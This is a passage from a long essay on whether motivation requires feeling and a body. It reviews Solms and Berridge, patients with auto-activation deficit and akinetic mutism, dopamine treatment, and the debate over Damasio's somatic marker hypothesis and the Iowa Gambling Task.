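The formula works for any regulated variable, so a mind with no biology could have drives in this sense. An engineer could give a machine a set point for its battery charge, or for the number of unanswered questions in its memory. But a thermostat also has a set point, and few people would say it wants the room to be warm. Robinson and Berridge's rats did more than a thermostat can when they used what they had learned about a lever to pursue something they had never needed before.

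### Feeling a need

Describing thirst as a distance from a set point leaves out how it feels. In the 2015 University of Cape Town lecture *Anatomy and Physiology of Intentionality*, the neuropsychologist Mark Solms says that the upper brainstem switches consciousness on, and that the consciousness it produces is pleasant or unpleasant. On his view, a need registers in the mind as a feeling, and circuits above the brainstem then prompt the animal to do something about it.

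Solms regards the dopamine system as the most important of these circuits. He gives the example of a dog in an open field, which sniffs the air and starts exploring, expecting that whatever it needs is out there somewhere. He adds that people can seek this way without moving, as when they search their memories or dream. If he is right, a brain in a vat could look for ways to meet its needs without limbs, but only if it felt those needs.

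Suri suspects that a deeper process produces both the feeling and the action, and that the feeling may play no part in causing the action. Greater hunger would then bring both a stronger urge and a longer walk for food, and people would naturally conclude that the urge caused the walk even if it did not. Suri infers that machines could select suitable actions, and pursue them with suitable intensity, without feeling anything.

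His main example, the worm that crosses an unpleasant barrier when it is hungry, does not settle whether the worm feels anything. *What if worms were sentient?* points out that scientists generally treat this kind of trade-off as evidence that an animal has experiences. The researchers assumed for the sake of argument that the worm was sentient and traced the trade-off between food and a nasty smell to a simple network of neurons. Suri would say that such a network can work without feeling, while someone who agrees with Solms could say that it produces a very simple feeling.

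Berridge cites an experiment in which people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions of the drug, and chose them over salt water, even when the dose was too low for them to notice any effect. This suggests that a reward can influence what people do without producing a feeling they can report. But these people already knew what cocaine felt like, and they may have worked for the infusions because of earlier, stronger doses. They may also have felt a craving before each infusion, even if they felt nothing after it.

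There is also evidence that a need can produce a feeling without much motivation. According to Berridge, people who become short of salt for the first time sometimes feel slightly ill but do not necessarily crave salt. Once they come across salt or something they associate with it, they can crave salt so intensely that they eat it by the handful.

This is awkward for the simplest version of Solms's view, in which we learn what we need from a feeling and then act on it. It fits his example of the dog better, since the dog explores before it knows what it is looking for. But it does not show that the feeling has no effect on what we do, as Suri suspects. Feeling ill might lead someone to try different foods until she found the salt. To find out, we would have to remove the feeling, leave the signals of need in place, and see whether she still went looking.

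## Patients who are conscious but lose the impulse to act

A few patients with brain damage come close to this experiment. The review *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes a 64-year-old retired police officer who stopped doing almost everything within two or three weeks. He could go more than 24 hours without eating or asking for food. His body must have been running short of energy, but he had no appetite. When someone gave him a meal, he ate it with the same apparent satisfaction whether or not it was a dish he used to like. He was fully conscious and said he was neither sad nor anxious. A scan showed tiny areas of damage in the basal ganglia on both sides of his brain.

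His case does not settle whether people act on a need because they feel it, since the damage may have removed the drive to eat along with the feeling of hunger. But he and patients like him are the nearest human equivalent of a conscious mind without motivation. Another such patient was a 19-year-old woman in Corsica who had survived carbon monoxide poisoning. One morning her parents left her on a bench in the village square to rest before going home, and she was still there after sunset. On another day she got badly sunburnt on a beach because she stayed where she was when the shadow of her umbrella moved.

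Both patients had living bodies, so the lack of a body cannot explain why they did so little. Being conscious and having a body did not guarantee that they would act.

### Auto-activation deficit

*Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients who became inert after poisoning damaged their brains. Their intelligence was normal and they had little or no difficulty moving, but they needed someone else to prompt them to act. In all three, the damage was mainly in the globus pallidus, which carries most of the basal ganglia's output.

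Two of the three also had repetitive behaviours that resembled compulsions. One of Laplane's early patients felt an absolute need to keep counting until reaching a multiple of nine. Like Radioman, this patient was strongly driven to do something that had no apparent point.

In *Auto-Activation Deficit* (2001), Laplane and Dubois gave the condition the name most researchers now use. They define it as a failure to start thoughts, actions or emotional responses spontaneously, and say that outside stimulation can completely reverse it. However, the review of athymhormia (an older name for much the same condition) reports that prompting sometimes fails.

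The review's most detailed case is a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After several small strokes, he told his neurologist, "I do things just because I ought to." He had no appetite and ate on principle. In seven years of appointments, he never began a conversation. He sat silent and motionless until the neurologist asked the first question, then gave a short, sensible answer. He never seemed bored while he waited, and when asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking of nothing.

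The professor is a real version of the man who ate soup on his doctor's advice, and he is some evidence against premise 2. He got up and ate because he thought he should, apparently without liking either. But he also said he had to force himself to get up, and forcing oneself is usually unpleasant, so he may have had some affect left. His blank face is weak evidence about what he felt, because the damage could have affected his expressions more than his feelings.

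His memory was intact and his intelligence was high. The one exception was a test in which patients sort cards by a rule they have to discover. He had not found the first rule after 50 attempts.

Reports of an empty mind also need careful interpretation, because researchers have defined "mind blanking" in very different ways (Andrillon and Demertzi, 2025, *Where is my mind*). One early definition involved a lack of conscious awareness, not just a lack of thoughts. If the professor was aware of the room while he waited, he was conscious without wanting to do anything. If he was aware of nothing, we can learn little about conscious minds from those silences. He answered as soon as someone spoke, which suggests that he was at least awake and listening, but he might also have had thoughts and forgotten them.

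### A broken circuit

The damage interrupts a circuit that runs from the frontal cortex to the striatum, then to the globus pallidus and the thalamus (a relay in the middle of the brain), and back to the frontal cortex. Damage at different points in this circuit can cause very similar symptoms. In *Loss of psychic self-activation with bithalamic infarction*, Bogousslavsky, Regli and colleagues (1991) described two people who became inert after strokes damaged the thalamus on both sides of the brain. They compared the patients to robots because the patients lacked emotional reactions and needed constant programming from outside.

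Damage to the basal ganglia does not always have this effect. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* reports a loss of initiative in 28 percent of people with damage to the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, but in only 10 percent of those with damage to the lentiform nuclei, which include the globus pallidus. The review of athymhormia suggests the loss may be temporary unless the damage affects both sides of the brain.

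Researchers disagree about what the circuit does. Laplane thought that the basal ganglia help to keep the frontal cortex active. In support of this, Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues scanned seven patients and found that the prefrontal cortex was using less energy than other parts of the brain. The review proposes more specifically that the circuit turns the emotional value of things into action. Its best evidence is a salesman who became inert after two small strokes in the thalamus. His memory and reasoning recovered within a year, but he remained inert. If his whole frontal cortex had been underactive, his thinking should have stayed poor too. However, blood flow to the inner part of his frontal cortex remained low throughout the year, so Laplane could still be right about that region.

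### Squeezing for money

*Disconnecting force from money* reports a test of whether these patients fail to turn the value of a reward into effort. The researchers compared 13 people with auto-activation deficit with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication. In one task, they told participants how hard to squeeze a hand grip. In the other, participants could win different sums of money, depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, as a sign of emotional response to the money.

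Patients with auto-activation deficit and patients with Parkinson's responded similarly to the instructions, and their skin responded similarly to the money. But only the patients with Parkinson's varied their grip with the amount at stake. The researchers concluded that the damage in auto-activation deficit had disconnected movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards.

The case reports leave open whether patients who act on request have lost their motivation altogether or have kept it and lost only the ability to get started. The paid task suggests they had lost the motivation itself, because the experimenters had already got them started and a bigger prize still made no difference to how hard they squeezed. The police officer's meals also suggest this. If he had lost only the ability to start, we would expect him to enjoy his favourite dishes more than the others once he was eating.

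The patients still had some motivation. Someone who does well on an intelligence test has to prefer right answers to wrong ones and correct mistakes along the way, which is hard to do by reflex. A patient who does this because a doctor has asked is favouring some outcomes over others, at least while the doctor is there. Perhaps the request gives the patient a goal strong enough to prompt action, while the patient's own goals have become too weak to do so.

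The skin responses are harder to interpret. They suggest that the patients' brains still registered what the money was worth, but sweating is a sign of arousal, not necessarily of pleasure. People with Parkinson's are also often apathetic, so a response like theirs may not be normal. Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues (2007), in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, found that healthy people squeezed harder for larger sums even when they could not report how much was at stake.

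The result also complicates the usual classification of these patients. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* (2006) distinguishes apathy in which emotional signals no longer influence behaviour from apathy in which people cannot activate their own thoughts and actions. It puts auto-activation deficit in the second group, as the most severe form of apathy. But if a patient's skin responds to money and their hand does not, an emotional signal seems to be failing to influence behaviour, which would put the patient in the first group as well.

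### Dreams

If these patients' minds are blank by day because nothing triggers their thoughts, REM sleep might provide a trigger, since signals from the brainstem may produce dreams during that stage. Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues (2013) investigated this in *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* by monitoring 13 patients and 13 healthy people for two nights and waking them during REM sleep. Six of the patients had completely blank minds during the day, and a seventh had a partly blank one.

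Four of the 13 patients reported some mental activity when the researchers woke them, compared with 92 percent of the healthy people. Two of those four had blank minds during the day. The patients' dreams were short and contained nothing strange or emotional. The researchers suggest that the brainstem can produce simple images by itself, but that a full dream, with a story and emotions, also requires higher areas of the cortex to interpret those images.

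So at least two people who reported no thoughts of their own while awake could have experiences when something inside the brain prompted them. This resembles their response to a doctor's question, except that a dream happens to a person without the person doing anything. The low number of dreams is less informative, because *Dream to Predict?* points out that patients like those Solms studied, who stopped reporting dreams after brain damage and became inert, may still dream but be unable to remember it.

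### A patient who got his interests back

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) reports the treatment of KD, a 41-year-old man, after strokes had damaged his globus pallidus on both sides. He had been outgoing, but he lost his job and then did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been a keen music fan, but after moving flat he never set up his stereo because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. His IQ was normal and he was not depressed.

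In one test, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green and then had to look at a target as fast as he could. An eye movement *t* milliseconds after the green light earned roughly 150 × e^(−t/100) pence, so the prize fell from 150 pence at the moment the light changed to 55 pence after a tenth of a second and 12 pence after a quarter of a second. Moving before green cost 10 pence. People take about a fifth of a second to start an eye movement, so winning a large prize required guessing when the light would change. Healthy people guessed on 42 percent of their attempts, and about half of those guesses won money. KD guessed on only 8 percent of his attempts and otherwise waited for green.

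KD may have waited out of caution rather than indifference, but a second test had no penalty. He had to look left or right as quickly as possible, and only one side earned a reward. The table gives average reaction times in milliseconds.

| | Side that paid | Side that did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 206 | 219 |
| KD before treatment | 235 | 236 |
| KD an hour after one dose of L-DOPA | 211 | 238 |
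| KD after 12 weeks of L-DOPA | 206 | 242 |
| KD after 4 weeks without medication | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| KD on ropinirole | 183 | 208 |

KD's apathy improved moderately on L-DOPA, the chemical that revived the mice without dopamine, and much more on ropinirole, which imitates dopamine at some of its receptors. He talked more spontaneously, took more interest in his surroundings and found a job. His score on an apathy scale fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, which is in the normal range.

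Practice cannot explain all of this, because the effect of reward disappeared when he stopped the medication and came back when he started again. But he is only one patient. Adam and colleagues compared L-DOPA with a placebo only in healthy volunteers, so his expectations may have contributed to his recovery in daily life.

A scan showed that the dopamine supply to KD's striatum was intact. So a person can have a normal supply of dopamine and still do very little if the circuit that uses it is damaged. The drugs may have acted on parts of the circuit that the strokes had spared, including some of the globus pallidus. A healthy brain in a vat would not have the injury that made KD apathetic, because removing the body would leave this circuit intact.

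The drugs do not help everyone. In *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019) describe LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. When he woke from a coma, he did nothing unless someone prompted him, and said his mind was completely empty. He thought he had no feelings, but that he might have some if something exceptionally intense happened. High doses of L-DOPA made no difference.

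Three years later, LD was choosing films to watch and going shopping. He also said he had more feelings and thoughts and was dreaming again. Between 15 and 36 months after the overdose, his scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive each improved by about 75 percent. His memory and ability to plan hardly improved.

LD's thinking and his motivation therefore seem to have depended on different things. His feelings and his motivation recovered together, as we would expect if premise 2 is true. But they would also have recovered together if both depended on one damaged circuit and neither caused the other.

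### Akinetic mutism

People with akinetic mutism do even less. They hardly speak or move, although they are not paralysed. Lyndon (2025) notes that the damage can be in many places, including the basal ganglia, the thalamus and the cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner surface of each hemisphere. These areas belong to circuits that link the frontal cortex with structures beneath it. Some neurologists have regarded milder losses of initiative as forms of the same condition.

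Because these patients respond so little, it can be hard to tell whether they are conscious. *Unconsciousness or unresponsiveness in Akinetic Mutism?* warns that some of them look like patients with disorders of consciousness. The most useful evidence therefore comes from people who recover enough to describe the experience. In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio describes a woman who lay silent and almost motionless after a stroke damaged both frontal lobes. When she could speak again, she told him that her silence had not distressed her and that she had simply had nothing to say.

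If she had been desperate to speak but unable to, her problem would have been closer to paralysis. Her account suggests that the wish to speak was missing too. But she gave this account afterwards, and she might have forgotten a wish she had at the time.

*Episodically Remitting Akinetic Mutism Following Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* describes a man whose case gives some reason to think that a person's concerns can survive losing the impulse to act. He would answer questions and follow simple commands, but he would not move, eat or use the toilet on his own initiative. Then he briefly became himself again. He wanted to know about the sale of his fishing boat, which he had loved, and he refused to believe that he had had a stroke. After a night's sleep he was mute again. About a year later he had a major seizure, and within three days his personality returned. The same thing happened after four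 more seizures during the following year.

While he lay mute, he would have done nothing to keep his boat, but whether he still wanted it depends on what a desire is. If a desire is a disposition to act, he may have, because the damage might have suppressed the disposition without destroying it, just as wrapping a glass in foam keeps it from breaking without making it less fragile. If a desire must show itself in feeling or in what the person attends to, he probably did not want the boat until his mutism ended.

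### A will to persevere

Damage to the cingulate cortex can contribute to akinetic mutism, and stimulating it can have something like the opposite effect. In *The will to persevere induced by electrical stimulation*, Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues (2013) passed a current through part of it in two patients with epilepsy. Both patients expected an imminent challenge and felt determined to overcome it. According to HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?*, the patients did not feel this when the researchers stimulated areas only five millimetres away or pretended to switch on the current. The neurologist William Seeley told Quanta Magazine, for *Inside the Brain's Salience Network* (2013), that the patients had a sense of "the need to act, the need to endure".

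The pretended stimulation makes it unlikely that the patients only felt what they expected to feel. But two patients' descriptions of feeling determined don't show whether the current would have made them work longer at a difficult task. A researcher who spoke to National Geographic thought the results fitted his theory that this area determines how much effort a task deserves. On his reading, the foreboding reflected how demanding the effort would be and the determination reflected a commitment to make it, although he advised caution about the comparison.

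The current also made the patients' hearts beat faster and produced sensations in the chest and neck. These changes might have been side effects or part of the feeling of determination. A brain in a vat would still have a cingulate cortex to stimulate but no heart to speed up, and these two cases cannot show whether it would feel the same determination.

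## Damasio's case that decisions depend on emotion

Unlike the retired police officer, who stopped doing almost everything, Elliot, the best-known patient in Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994), kept doing things, but they went so badly that he lost his savings, several jobs and two marriages. Damasio came to believe that Elliot chose badly because he no longer felt much emotion, and developed a theory of how emotion affects decisions.

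Damasio recalls in the book's introduction that he grew up believing that sound decisions come from a cool head, and imagined that reason and emotion had separate systems in the brain. His patients changed his mind, and he came to argue that people need emotion to reason well about their own lives, and that emotion depends on the brain's exchanges with the body. If he is right, his work gives some medical support to premise 2, that favouring an outcome requires affect, and to premise 3, that affect requires a body or reward chemistry.

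### Elliot

When Elliot was 35, surgeons treated his brain tumour by removing the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, on both sides. *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses* (Colombetti, 2008) describes his life before and after the operation. He had been the chief accountant of a home-building firm and a married father of two. Afterwards, despite his relatives' warnings, he put all his money into a business with a man the firm had fired, and he went bankrupt. He lost one job after another because he was late and disorganised. His wife left him, and a month after the divorce he remarried, again against his relatives' advice. That marriage lasted two years.

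He also had trouble with small decisions. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, going over the seating plan, the menu and the management of each one. Some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. He refused to throw away dead houseplants, six broken fans and five broken television sets.

Yet Elliot scored normally or better on tests of intelligence and memory. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, describe problems that Damasio and a colleague gave him in 1991. Asked how he would persuade a friend to watch a different television programme, Elliot thought of more solutions than healthy people did, including taking turns and getting rid of the television. He also listed more consequences of giving in to a temptation such as keeping the extra money when a bank teller pays out too much, and he was good at planning how to make friends in a new neighbourhood.

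So Elliot could work out what to do, at least on paper, but Damasio thought he lacked feeling. In one experiment, patients with this kind of damage looked silently at pictures of car crashes and nudes and didn't sweat, though such pictures make other people sweat. But when they described the pictures aloud, they sweated as much as anyone else. Linquist and Bartol suggest that the patients may have had a problem with perception. This seems possible, since they could still react emotionally when they talked about the pictures.

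Damasio compared Elliot to Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an 1848 accident that drove an iron rod through the front of his brain. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reports that Gage seemed as intelligent as before but made risky financial decisions and could not keep a job.

Dulled emotion may have caused Elliot's bad decisions, but these histories cannot establish it. As in LD's case, a single injury could explain both.

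### Half an hour on two dates

Discover's *Thinking Faster* quotes Damasio's description of another of his patients, who had to choose between two dates for his next appointment. For most of half an hour, the patient listed reasons for and against each date, such as his other engagements.

Damasio uses stories like this to argue against the idea that people decide by calculating pros and cons alone. He says someone who relied on calculation would at best take far too long, and at worst lose track of the calculation and never decide. Most people would have picked one of the dates after a few seconds, when the difference between them no longer seemed worth the trouble. Damasio thinks people normally sense through emotion that they have reached that point.

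The story gives less support to the claim that a mind without emotion would do nothing. The professor with auto-activation deficit sat in silence until his neurologist spoke to him, but Damasio's patient spent half an hour comparing dates. Comparing dates is a mental action, so he seems to have favoured finding the better date even though he could not settle on either.

A simple rule, such as taking the earlier date if he was still unsure after a minute, could also have ended his deliberation without a feeling. He would have needed a tendency to follow the rule, for the same reason that Carroll's Tortoise needed a tendency to draw conclusions, but it is not obvious that this tendency has to involve emotion.

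### From a bad outcome to a gut feeling

Suppose a woman lends money to a charming colleague, who disappears with it. When she finds out, her heart pounds and her stomach tightens. Her brain associates this reaction with the kind of person he was and the kind of favour he asked for. Years later, another charming acquaintance asks her for a loan. She imagines saying yes, and her brain brings back part of the old reaction. Her stomach tightens before she has thought about the risk, and she becomes less inclined to agree.

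Damasio calls this bodily reaction a somatic marker, from the Greek word for body. It is learned from past outcomes and marks an option as good or bad before or during deliberation. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues compare a negative marker to an alarm bell and a positive one to a "beacon of incentive". The woman may notice her reaction as a gut feeling, but Damasio thinks it can also influence her without her awareness.

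On his theory, markers save time because the woman can dismiss the loan at once and reason only about the options that are left. A marker can also keep an option in her mind and hold her attention on it, so that she thinks harder about what could go wrong.

According to the theory, the amygdala, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, helps produce her first reaction when she discovers that the money is gone. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects that reaction with later thoughts of similar situations. If she had Elliot's injury, she could still remember the colleague and explain why lending to strangers is risky, but her stomach would not tighten, and she might hand over the money.

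The brain can also bypass the body through what Damasio calls the as-if body loop. It simulates the signals that a tight stomach would send, without tightening the stomach. This is faster because the brain does not have to wait for the body to respond. Dunn and colleagues compare it to the way the brain predicts the results of a movement before the muscles have finished making it.

On Damasio's theory, a brain cut off from bodily signals might still use the as-if body loop to make decisions. If the woman's brain were in a vat, it would have no stomach to tighten, but it might simulate the tightening and turn down the loan. It is unclear whether it could keep doing this for years without a body to correct the simulation.

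Damasio also makes a more general argument, which Linquist and Bartol quote. We must rank options to choose between them, we need criteria to rank them, and somatic markers supply those criteria. The first two steps are close to premise 1, that acting on purpose involves favouring some outcomes over others. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Chalmers would reject because his Vulcan astronomer ranks her options by importance. To show that people cannot do the same, Damasio needs evidence about how they choose.

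### Four decks of cards

Damasio and his colleagues have relied most on evidence from the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that Antoine Bechara designed in Damasio's laboratory. The player starts with a $2,000 loan in play money and four decks of cards. On each turn the player takes a card from any deck and wins some money, but some cards also carry a penalty. The aim is to make as much money as possible. The researchers stop the game after 100 cards but do not tell the player in advance when it will end.

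| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalties | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $25 to $75 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | $250 | +$250 |

Ten cards from deck A or B bring in $1,000, at $100 each, but cost $1,250, so the player loses $250, or $25 a card on average. Ten cards from deck C or D bring in $500, at $50 each, and cost $250, so the player gains an average of $25 a card. Someone who took all 100 cards from decks A and B would lose $2,500, which is more than the loan.

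In the first experiment, in 1994, the researchers compared 44 healthy people with six patients whose brain damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. At first, both groups preferred the bad decks, which offered bigger wins. The healthy players moved to the good decks, on average between the 20th and 40th card, and finished with a profit. The patients kept going back to the bad decks and finished with a loss. Elliot played several times without improving, although healthy people did better with practice.

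In 1996 the researchers also measured players' sweating through skin conductance. Everyone sweated after winning or losing money. After a while, the 12 healthy players also began to sweat in the few seconds before they took a card, and they sweated more when about to choose from a bad deck. The seven patients never sweated in advance. The researchers took the early sweating to be a somatic marker that warned healthy players away from the bad decks.

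A third experiment, in 1997, seemed to show that the warning came before the players understood the game. The researchers interrupted ten healthy players and six patients every ten cards and asked what they thought was going on. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about the decks by around the 50th card and a clear understanding by around the 80th. But they began to sweat before risky choices, and to prefer the good decks, before they reported any hunch. Some healthy players never reached a clear understanding but still played well. Half the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

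The patients' behaviour is the most interesting result for the theory of motivation. A player who knows that a deck loses money and wants to win, but still chooses that deck, resembles the woman who knew she should save for her pension but could not bring herself to do it. Neither acted on what they knew, although the woman did nothing and the player made the wrong choice.

The researchers built another version of the game to test whether the patients chose badly because they could not resist a $100 win or did not mind penalties. In this version, the good decks had larger immediate penalties and still larger rewards later. The patients did badly at this too. If they had been greedy for large wins or indifferent to penalties, they should have done well in one of the two games.

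### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players knew as little as they seemed to. The Iowa researchers had asked players to say everything they knew and felt about the game. People often leave things out when they answer such open questions, especially things they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students the original questions and got similar results. They asked another 20 to rate each deck, estimate its average gain or loss, and name the deck they would choose if they had to keep to one for the rest of the game.

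Most of the second group could already identify a good choice when the researchers first questioned them, after 20 cards. When players chose well, they could nearly always say something about the decks that explained the choice. They described the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. So the experiment gave no reason to think that an unconscious signal was guiding them before they knew what to do.

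Bechara and colleagues replied that this missed the point of the theory. A somatic marker may be conscious or unconscious, and the player may or may not understand the game. They claimed that knowledge without an emotional signal does not guarantee a good choice. They saw further evidence in the healthy students who knew the best strategy but did not always follow it.

Maia and McClelland (2005) gave a simpler explanation of the students' behaviour in their reply. A player who is not yet certain about the decks should sometimes try one that looks worse, to learn more about it. They also found that at least 80 percent of their own players had realised by the 50th card that the $50 decks were the good ones. They said that the Iowa researchers had no statistically significant evidence of a difference in sweating before that point, so players might have sweated because they knew they were taking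 a risk.

Bechara and colleagues are right that their theory does not require players to be ignorant. But their reply weakens their evidence. If the sweating came before the knowledge, the knowledge could not have caused it. Once players know the decks are risky, the sweating might result from that knowledge and not influence their choices.

The patients' results are harder to explain away. Bechara and colleagues asked why the patients who understood the game did not sweat, if understanding makes people sweat. Maia and McClelland answered that the injury might have stopped the patients' knowledge from affecting either their choices or their sweating. In that case, the lack of sweating would not have caused the bad choices.

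Later experiments have given Damasio's case little support. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, questioned players every ten cards while measuring their skin conductance. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports that Fernie and Tunney's players did well although they never sweated more before choosing from one kind of deck than another. Most had some knowledge of the decks from around the 20th card, but it was far from complete. So players seemed able to do well without a bodily warning or a full understanding of the game.

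### What sweating can tell us

Sweating shows that someone is aroused, but not whether they are drawn to a deck or wary of it. In the original game, the bad decks also had the larger wins and penalties. In 2002 Tomb and colleagues gave the good decks the larger sums instead. Ten cards from a good deck won $2,250 and lost $1,500, while ten from a bad deck won $250 and lost $1,000. Players chose the good decks, and sweated more before doing so than before choosing a bad one. This suggests that players in the original game had been reacting to the amount of money at stake.

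Damasio and his colleagues replied that the sweating might have been a warning in the first game and an encouragement in the second. Their theory allows for this because it includes positive markers. But as Maia and McClelland point out, the player would then need some other bodily signal to distinguish a warning from an encouragement, and the Iowa researchers had not found one.

In *Go for Broke*, Wright, Rakow and Russo (2017) kept the payoffs the same but asked some players to lose as much money as possible. This makes A and B the decks to choose and C and D the ones to avoid, so somatic markers should switch from one pair to the other. The players learned to lose, but the researchers found no consistent link between sweating before a choice and avoiding the wrong decks. The experiment is useful because it separates what a deck pays from whether it serves the player's goal, but it measured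 only sweating, and a marker might take some other form.

In their review, Dunn and colleagues found little evidence that signals from the body *caused* people to play the Iowa task well. Most of the evidence from the task is a correlation between bodily reactions and good play. They thought there was reasonable support for Damasio's account of which brain areas are involved, but concluded that the theory as a whole needed more evidence to remain tenable.

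### Trouble changing course

Maia and McClelland had another explanation for the patients' losses. The bad decks are good at first, so to play well, people have to stop doing something that has worked. According to *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, the first penalty in deck B comes on the ninth card. A player who takes eight cards from deck B has won $800, compared with $400 for eight cards from deck D. The ninth card from deck B wins another $100 but brings a penalty of $1,250, which leaves the player $350 down.

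Patients with damage in this area often find that difficult. In one experiment, they earned points by touching one pattern on a screen and leaving another alone. When the researchers reversed the rule, the patients could say that it had changed but kept responding as before. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah then tried a version of the Iowa task with the cards in a different order, so that the bad decks no longer looked better at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage played this version about as well as healthy people. If they had needed somatic markers to tell good decks from bad, they should have struggled with it too.

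Bechara and colleagues answered that people need a signal to stop doing what has worked, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They also pointed out that the patients, like other people, leave a bad deck after a penalty, but go back to it sooner and more often. Many such patients also do very well on a test that requires them to keep changing the rule they use to sort cards.

Maia and McClelland replied that switching from sorting cards by colour to sorting them by shape is a different kind of change from a reversal, and depends on a different part of the frontal lobes. They also noted that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, which helps to select actions. Damage to the parts of the striatum that receive this connection causes the same trouble with reversals. A signal could therefore travel from the cortex to the striatum without going through the body.

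The reordered cards seem to be the strongest evidence against Damasio's explanation. His supporters could call the signal that makes someone change course a somatic marker, but their theory would then no longer be about the body, because a signal sent directly from the cortex to the striatum is not a bodily reaction.

### Choosing well and choosing at all

Damasio describes Elliot as too indecisive to pick a restaurant, yet rash enough to put all his savings into a doubtful business. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. Colombetti thinks that Damasio's theory has the same problem, and that it is really two hypotheses.

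The general hypothesis is that every decision requires somatic states, because having a preference consists in having such states. It predicts that someone without them would think endlessly and never choose. The specific hypothesis is that somatic markers let people take account of long-term consequences. It predicts that someone without them would choose readily, but would pick whichever option brings a reward soonest.

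Bechara and his colleagues interpreted their patients' losses as support for the specific hypothesis, and said that the patients had "myopia for the future". Colombetti objects that players don't need to think about the future to win the card game. Even a player who cares only about the next card should choose a good deck, because, judging by past cards, the next card from a good deck will win $25 on average, while the next one from a bad deck will lose $25. A better test would have people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, such as $50 today or $100 next year, and check whether a bodily reaction comes before the patient choices but not the impatient ones.

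The specific hypothesis would not support premise 2 even if it were true. A man who spends his rent money on a night out has neglected the future, but he has still favoured something. Bechara and colleagues also mention tasks in which patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people. Emotion can therefore improve or worsen a choice without being necessary for making one.

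Only the general hypothesis would support premise 2, and if the card game is evidence either way, it is evidence against that hypothesis. The patients could still choose, and they reliably preferred the bad decks without the anticipatory sweating that was supposed to embody a preference. Patients with damage to both amygdalae do not sweat even after they win or lose, yet they choose in much the same way.

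Someone who believes the general hypothesis can say that these patients had other somatic markers, which the researchers did not measure. Damasio counts changes in the organs, muscles and hormones, as well as the brain's simulations of them. If a patient chooses tea over coffee without sweating, perhaps his heart rate changed, or a muscle tensed, or his brain ran the as-if body loop. Believers can say the same about people who choose well despite having lost much of the feedback from their bodies. Colombetti concludes that the hypothesis is almost impossible to disprove in the laboratory. It could still be true, but if it is compatible with every way that patients might play cards, how they actually play is not evidence for it.

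Like Carruthers's theory, the general hypothesis would support premise 2 only if people had to feel the reactions that guide their decisions. But Damasio accepts that somatic markers can work without the person feeling anything.

Linquist and Bartol divide the theory much more finely than Colombetti does. They separate a decision into noticing that one is needed, thinking of options, deliberating, evaluating, and carrying out the choice. Deliberating includes both finding relevant considerations and knowing when to stop, and evaluating includes both valuing the options and ranking them. Somatic markers therefore have six possible roles before the choice is carried out. In each role, markers might improve speed, accuracy or both, and they might be necessary or merely helpful, which gives 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 hypotheses. Markers might also be necessary or merely helpful for carrying out the choice,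 which adds two more hypotheses, for a total of 38.

Some critics think Damasio has concentrated on the wrong stages of decision-making. His patient Elliot did well on the early tests of thinking up options and deliberating about them, so he probably had trouble either noticing that he had a decision to make or acting on it. A 1985 report fits the second possibility. It describes him as "not spontaneously motivated for action" and says that when he woke up, nothing seemed ready to propel him into his daily routine.

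This suggestion rests mainly on one patient, Elliot, and the reports about him conflict. In 1985 he answered moral questions without hesitation, while in 1991 he was reluctant to choose and needed prompting. The tests also used imaginary situations. Listing the consequences of keeping a bank's money does not require someone to care whether he keeps it, so Elliot might have had trouble valuing the options in his own life without the tests revealing it.

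If Linquist and Bartol are right that somatic markers help people carry out their decisions, Damasio's theory would be more relevant to motivation than the card game suggests. But it would still not support premise 2, because Elliot could favour going to work over spending the day washing his hair and yet have difficulty leaving the bathroom.

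## What is left when the brain is cut off from the body

The psychologist William James, in *What is an Emotion?* (1884), argued that an emotion is the experience of a bodily reaction. Common sense says that a man who loses his fortune feels sorry and therefore weeps. James reversed the order. The man's body reacts as soon as he takes in the news, and his sorrow is his feeling of that reaction. (James used "emotion" for what Damasio calls a feeling.)

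James supported this with a thought experiment, which The Marginalian (2016) quotes, about imagining a strong emotion and then taking away all the feelings of its bodily symptoms. He thought that only "a cold and neutral state of intellectual perception" would remain. A ruined man would know that he was ruined but would not be sorry. James called a purely disembodied human emotion "a nonentity".

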